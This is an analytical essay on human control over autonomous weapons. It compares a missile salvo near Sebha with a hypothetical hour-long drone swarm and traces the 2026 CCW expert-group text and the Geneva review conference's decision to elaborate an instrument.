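The Red Cross (ICRC) relies mainly on limits. Since 2021 it has asked states to restrict autonomous weapons' types of target and the area, duration and scale of their use, to keep them away from civilians, and to ensure that a person can supervise them and switch them off. The December draft by the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS) had similar limits, including one on the number of engagements a system may undertake autonomously. It also included a provision that systems should allow timely deactivation "and/or"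 destroy or disable themselves. Under that wording, a missile that disables itself after missing its target might comply even if nobody can recall it.

The Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (ICRC, August 2026) proposes two further rules. The first would ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence or that use people as a target profile. The second would restrict all other autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank hardly ever becomes a civilian object within 20 seconds, but a target that is lawful only because of its use can lose that status between approval and impact. The paper gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use.

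American officials have explained that the "appropriate levels of human judgment" in US policy vary with the weapon and the situation, so the phrase sets no fixed minimum of time or attention. The policy may also change soon. A presidential memorandum in early June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. In late July, Just Security was still arguing that the Pentagon's definitions needed an update. The 90 days ended in September, and there seems to be no public report of a new directive.

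In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, the manual on how American forces decide what to attack, without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries the Bloomberg report, quotes the document as describing current systems as ones "in which a human initiates actions" and future systems as ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That is a move from in the loop to on the loop. Asked about this, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The two statements are compatible if the official meant present practice and the document describes plans, but the official's "always" is a stronger commitment than the written policy makes.

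Britain's formula since 2022 has been "context-appropriate human involvement". The British government accepts that this may mean real-time supervision, or control through limits that people set on a system beforehand. It therefore accepts in principle that decisions made before launch can be enough, but leaves open which limits suffice in which context.

Hepworth and colleagues take this further with "meaningful human command", which leaves others to carry out an officer's intent. A good subordinate who finds a wedding party among the tanks will realise that the order no longer fits, but a missile will turn away only if someone programmed that exception beforehand and its seeker can recognise one.

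These positions are closer than the slogans suggest, because none of them requires a person to approve every target. They differ mainly over who sets the limits before launch, how tight those limits must be, and whether someone must be able to intervene afterwards.

### The tank park and the hour-long swarm

The salvo near Sebha is a favourable case for decisions made before launch. For an unfavourable one, suppose a commander sends 24 drones into a region crossed by roads. The drones search for mobile rocket launchers for an hour and reassign targets among themselves as they find launchers or some of them are lost.

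| | Near Sebha | Hour-long swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Area | One compound | A region crossed by roads |
| Targets | Armoured vehicles | Mobile launchers |
| Time from launch to last impact | Not published, probably short | Up to an hour |
| Who attacks what | Missiles choose by a rule set before launch | Drones change it in flight |
| Recall | None described | Only while the link holds |

Area, time and civilian traffic combine, and a rough calculation shows how strongly. The average number of civilian vehicles that enter after the last check is

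new vehicles = vehicles entering per hour × hours since the last check

If one civilian vehicle an hour enters a desert compound, an average of 1 × 20/3,600 will enter during a 20-second missile flight, or about one in every 180 salvos. If 30 an hour enter the drones' region, 30 will enter during the drones' one-hour attack. If the software mistakes 2 per cent of civilian vehicles for targets, as in the earlier example, these arrivals will on average add one wrong target in about 9,000 salvos at the compound and 0.6 in every drone attack.

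The formula measures time from the last check of the target, not from launch. The Tornado crews had flown from southern Italy, so any information about the compound from before take-off would have been hours old when they arrived. If it was three hours old and nobody checked again, an average of three civilian vehicles would have entered, and the missiles' short flight would have added little to the risk. The case for calling the Sebha salvo a controlled attack therefore depends more on when the compound was last checked than on anything the missiles did, but none of the accounts gives that time.

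Assuming the area had been observed recently, the salvo does well by most of the standards. Tanks are military objectives by nature, the area was a single compound, and each missile could attack only once. Britain's formula allows control through such limits. The result is less clear under Roff and Moyes's definition, because the crews apparently had no way to intervene after launch. It seems more sensible to let a very short flight make up for this than to read the definition strictly, since a strict reading would fail ordinary artillery as well as the salvo.

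The swarm's targets are also military objectives by nature, but that does not make the commander's decisions before launch sufficient. He has approved only a description of the targets. After half an hour his knowledge of the region is out of date, and the drones may be attacking launchers he has never heard of, in villages he has never looked at. The December draft contained a rule for such cases, that a system must not significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention. Whether reassigning drones breaks the rule depends on what counts as a parameter. Swapping two drones between launchers in open fields changes nothing the commander cared about, but sending a second drone to a launcher beside a farmhouse may change the risk to civilians, which he did care about.

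A fixed target list would help a great deal. If the same 24 drones had a list of aircraft shelters at known locations, the commander's identification would still be current after an hour's flight, because concrete shelters do not move. But people can still walk up to a shelter, so he would need either a way to recall the drones or good reason to think the airfield is closed to civilians.

With mobile targets, the commander's approval could lapse unless he renews it. Suppose that before each renewal he looks at 24 possible targets for ten seconds each, which takes four minutes. If he renews every five minutes, he is busy 80 per cent of the time, above the 70 per cent at which performance fell off in the Tomahawk experiment. If he renews every ten minutes, he is busy 40 per cent of the time, but an average of five new vehicles enter between renewals. Five is much better than 30, though renewal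 depends on a working link, and drones that lose theirs would have to stop attacking. Armies that automated the last part of a flight to beat jamming would be reluctant to accept that restriction.

Approval given before launch becomes meaningless when several conditions fail together, especially when targets can move, civilians come and go, and nobody checks again. A single failed condition can be tolerable. For example, a long flight is tolerable against a shelter, which cannot move, and a missile that cannot be recalled is tolerable against an empty compound that someone has just checked.

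### An approval that nobody could have refused

Critics of prior approval can point out that it is easy to fake. If a commander signs a form that permits attacks on "armour" in a province for a week, every strike that week complies with a rule requiring human approval, even though he has decided almost nothing. Roff and Moyes feared that the term "attack" would be stretched in this way, and software makes this easy because the same signature can cover 24 missiles or 2,400.

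One way to tell a real approval from a formal one is to ask what would have made the commander refuse, and whether he could have found it out. During the Libya campaign, commanders called off the Storm Shadow attack in Tripoli because they saw journalists at the target. If someone had reported a bus in the tank park near Sebha, the commanders there could have refused too. A commander who approves strikes across a province for a week can name facts that would change his mind, such as a convoy of refugees on the north road on Thursday, but he cannot learn them when he gives his approval on Monday.

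The opposite objection is that a law requiring a person to approve every target would forbid functions of existing weapons, such as Brimstone's area search and the automatic mode of the Phalanx naval gun. An army that obeyed the law might also lose to one that did not. The new American doctrine, as NDTV quotes it, makes this argument when it says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

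The objection is sound against a rule that a human must approve each target separately. Such a rule might not protect anyone, since nobody can properly judge 24 targets during a 20-second flight. But hardly any of the main participants in the debate are asking for it. Anews reports that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest.

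The argument from speed is much weaker against limits set in advance. A boundary, an expiry time and a closed list of targets cause no delay after launch. But drones that must stay inside a boundary cannot chase tanks that scatter beyond it, and an enemy who learns where the boundary runs can shelter outside it. A government may decide that these drawbacks are too great in a particular war, but it is then giving up some civilian safety to hit more targets, and it should not describe that choice as a matter of reaction time.

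### Thirty hours in Geneva

Governments discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can stop any decision. On 31 August 2026 the Dutch chair of the expert group, Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that they had 30 hours left to finish three years of work, according to an OhmyNews article by a participant from a South Korean peace group, *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다* ("Ten years of delay, thirty hours of cramming... the threshold for AI weapons has dropped"). The delegates had to agree on elements that a future instrument might contain, without deciding whether it would be binding.

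The Chair presented a revised draft on Thursday 3 September. He had removed a paragraph against making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring systems that cannot comply with the law of war. He explains in the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties states already have. Switzerland called the rest a minimum and warned that further deletions would put the whole package at risk. The Chair moved the paragraphs on the human role to informal talks that evening.

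On Friday the parties met in private. They "stopped the clock", a diplomatic practice for meeting a deadline after it has passed, and finished early on Saturday. The official date of adoption is therefore 4 September.

The best-known late change replaced the draft's requirement for "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgement". According to OhmyNews, the United States led support for the new wording, and Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea backed it. Ireland, Norway, Pakistan, Brazil and China wanted to keep judgement first. Egypt objected that a state might claim to comply merely by fitting a safety device to the machine.

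The word order alone seems to matter little, since an earlier draft, from November 2024, also put control first, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. But that draft's phrase was "human control and judgement", where "human" applies to both words. In the final version "human" applies only to judgement, which leaves room to argue that an automatic boundary counts as control by itself. The 2024 draft would also have prohibited the use of systems that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, whereas the December 2025 draft said only that these were "needed".

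Ireland and Norway got a sentence added that partly answers Egypt. Under it, people need to judge which measures the law of war requires and carry them out, no matter how control is exercised. For a salvo, this sentence matters more than the word order because it places the human decision where a missile crew can make it, in the choice of area, time and means of stopping. It also rules out leaving that choice to a safety device, though it does not specify how good the choice has to be.

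Delegates also argued over whether the text should read "the specific group of targets" or "a group of specific targets". The first wording stayed, although the Red Cross and several states, including Pakistan, Brazil and Austria, wanted the second, which would require people to identify each target. Pakistan's delegate feared that under the first wording a profile, such as men in uniform with weapons, might count as a "specific group", which would exclude a system from the definition.

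The Chair then put an interpretation on record, in a statement that appears in the automatic United Nations transcript of the last day. Under his interpretation, a specific group is one that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, "for example, a particular formation". A category within which the system picks its own objects is not a specific group, and a system that works this way remains inside the definition. This answers Pakistan's worry if governments accept the Chair's reading, but that reading is in his statement, not in the text he was explaining.

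Even with his reading, the Sebha salvo is hard to classify. Commanders apparently chose that particular tank park, so people had determined the group. But the missiles searched an area for anything that matched a type, which is a category. If the first description governs, the attack may fall outside the definition, and none of the measures would apply to it. The Chair also said that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or on how designers meant people to use it. A Brimstone with an area-search mode would then be an autonomous weapon under the text even when its crew picked every target by hand. The text would not ban it for that reason, but the requirements for control and judgement would apply.

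Other deletions bear more directly on swarms. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, as well as to ethical considerations and the design and development of weapons. It names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text. The first four terms add little for a missile with a short flight and one type of target. But if a swarm spends an hour reassigning its targets and a drone hits a farmhouse, investigators need a record of which drone changed its target and why.

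The existing law on responsibility still applies to such an attack, so OhmyNews goes too far in concluding that nobody need answer for one any more. The final text also keeps measures on accountability and a requirement that people can understand a system's use and expected effects, as the Chair told a preparatory meeting the following week (transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). At the same meeting, Austria complained of "partly fundamental changes" that a few delegations had introduced at the last minute.

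The text is not binding. Before its adoption, Turkey put on record that the text creates no new obligations and does not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey also reads the rule on mission parameters as allowing autonomous functions within limits that a person has authorised beforehand. A commander could reasonably cite that reading to justify a missile salvo, but could also cite it to justify the hour-long swarm if the authorised limits were wide enough. Russia said at the preparatory meeting that each state should decide for itself what form control takes.

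### "Elaborate", not "negotiate"

The Seventh Review Conference of the convention met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the text. The Red Cross wanted treaty negotiations to start in 2027. By September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, formally proposed starting negotiations, according to an Associated Press report published by WFTV, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

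They did not succeed. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed a binding commitment, and that Russia's procedural objections led to the cancellation of several formal meetings that week. Talks ran past four in the morning on Saturday 21 November before the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument within two years.

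Some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relies on the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that the agreed verb was "develop". The difference may come from translation, since RTS broadcasts in French and *élaborer* can mean either. Either word commits governments to producing a text but not to being bound by it.

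The expert group may also recommend the instrument's legal form, including a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument remained open. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to the 163 states that had voted in a UN General Assembly committee the month before to call for negotiations. A majority is enough to pass a resolution in the Assembly, but in the convention the governments that refused a binding commitment in November can refuse it again in 2028.
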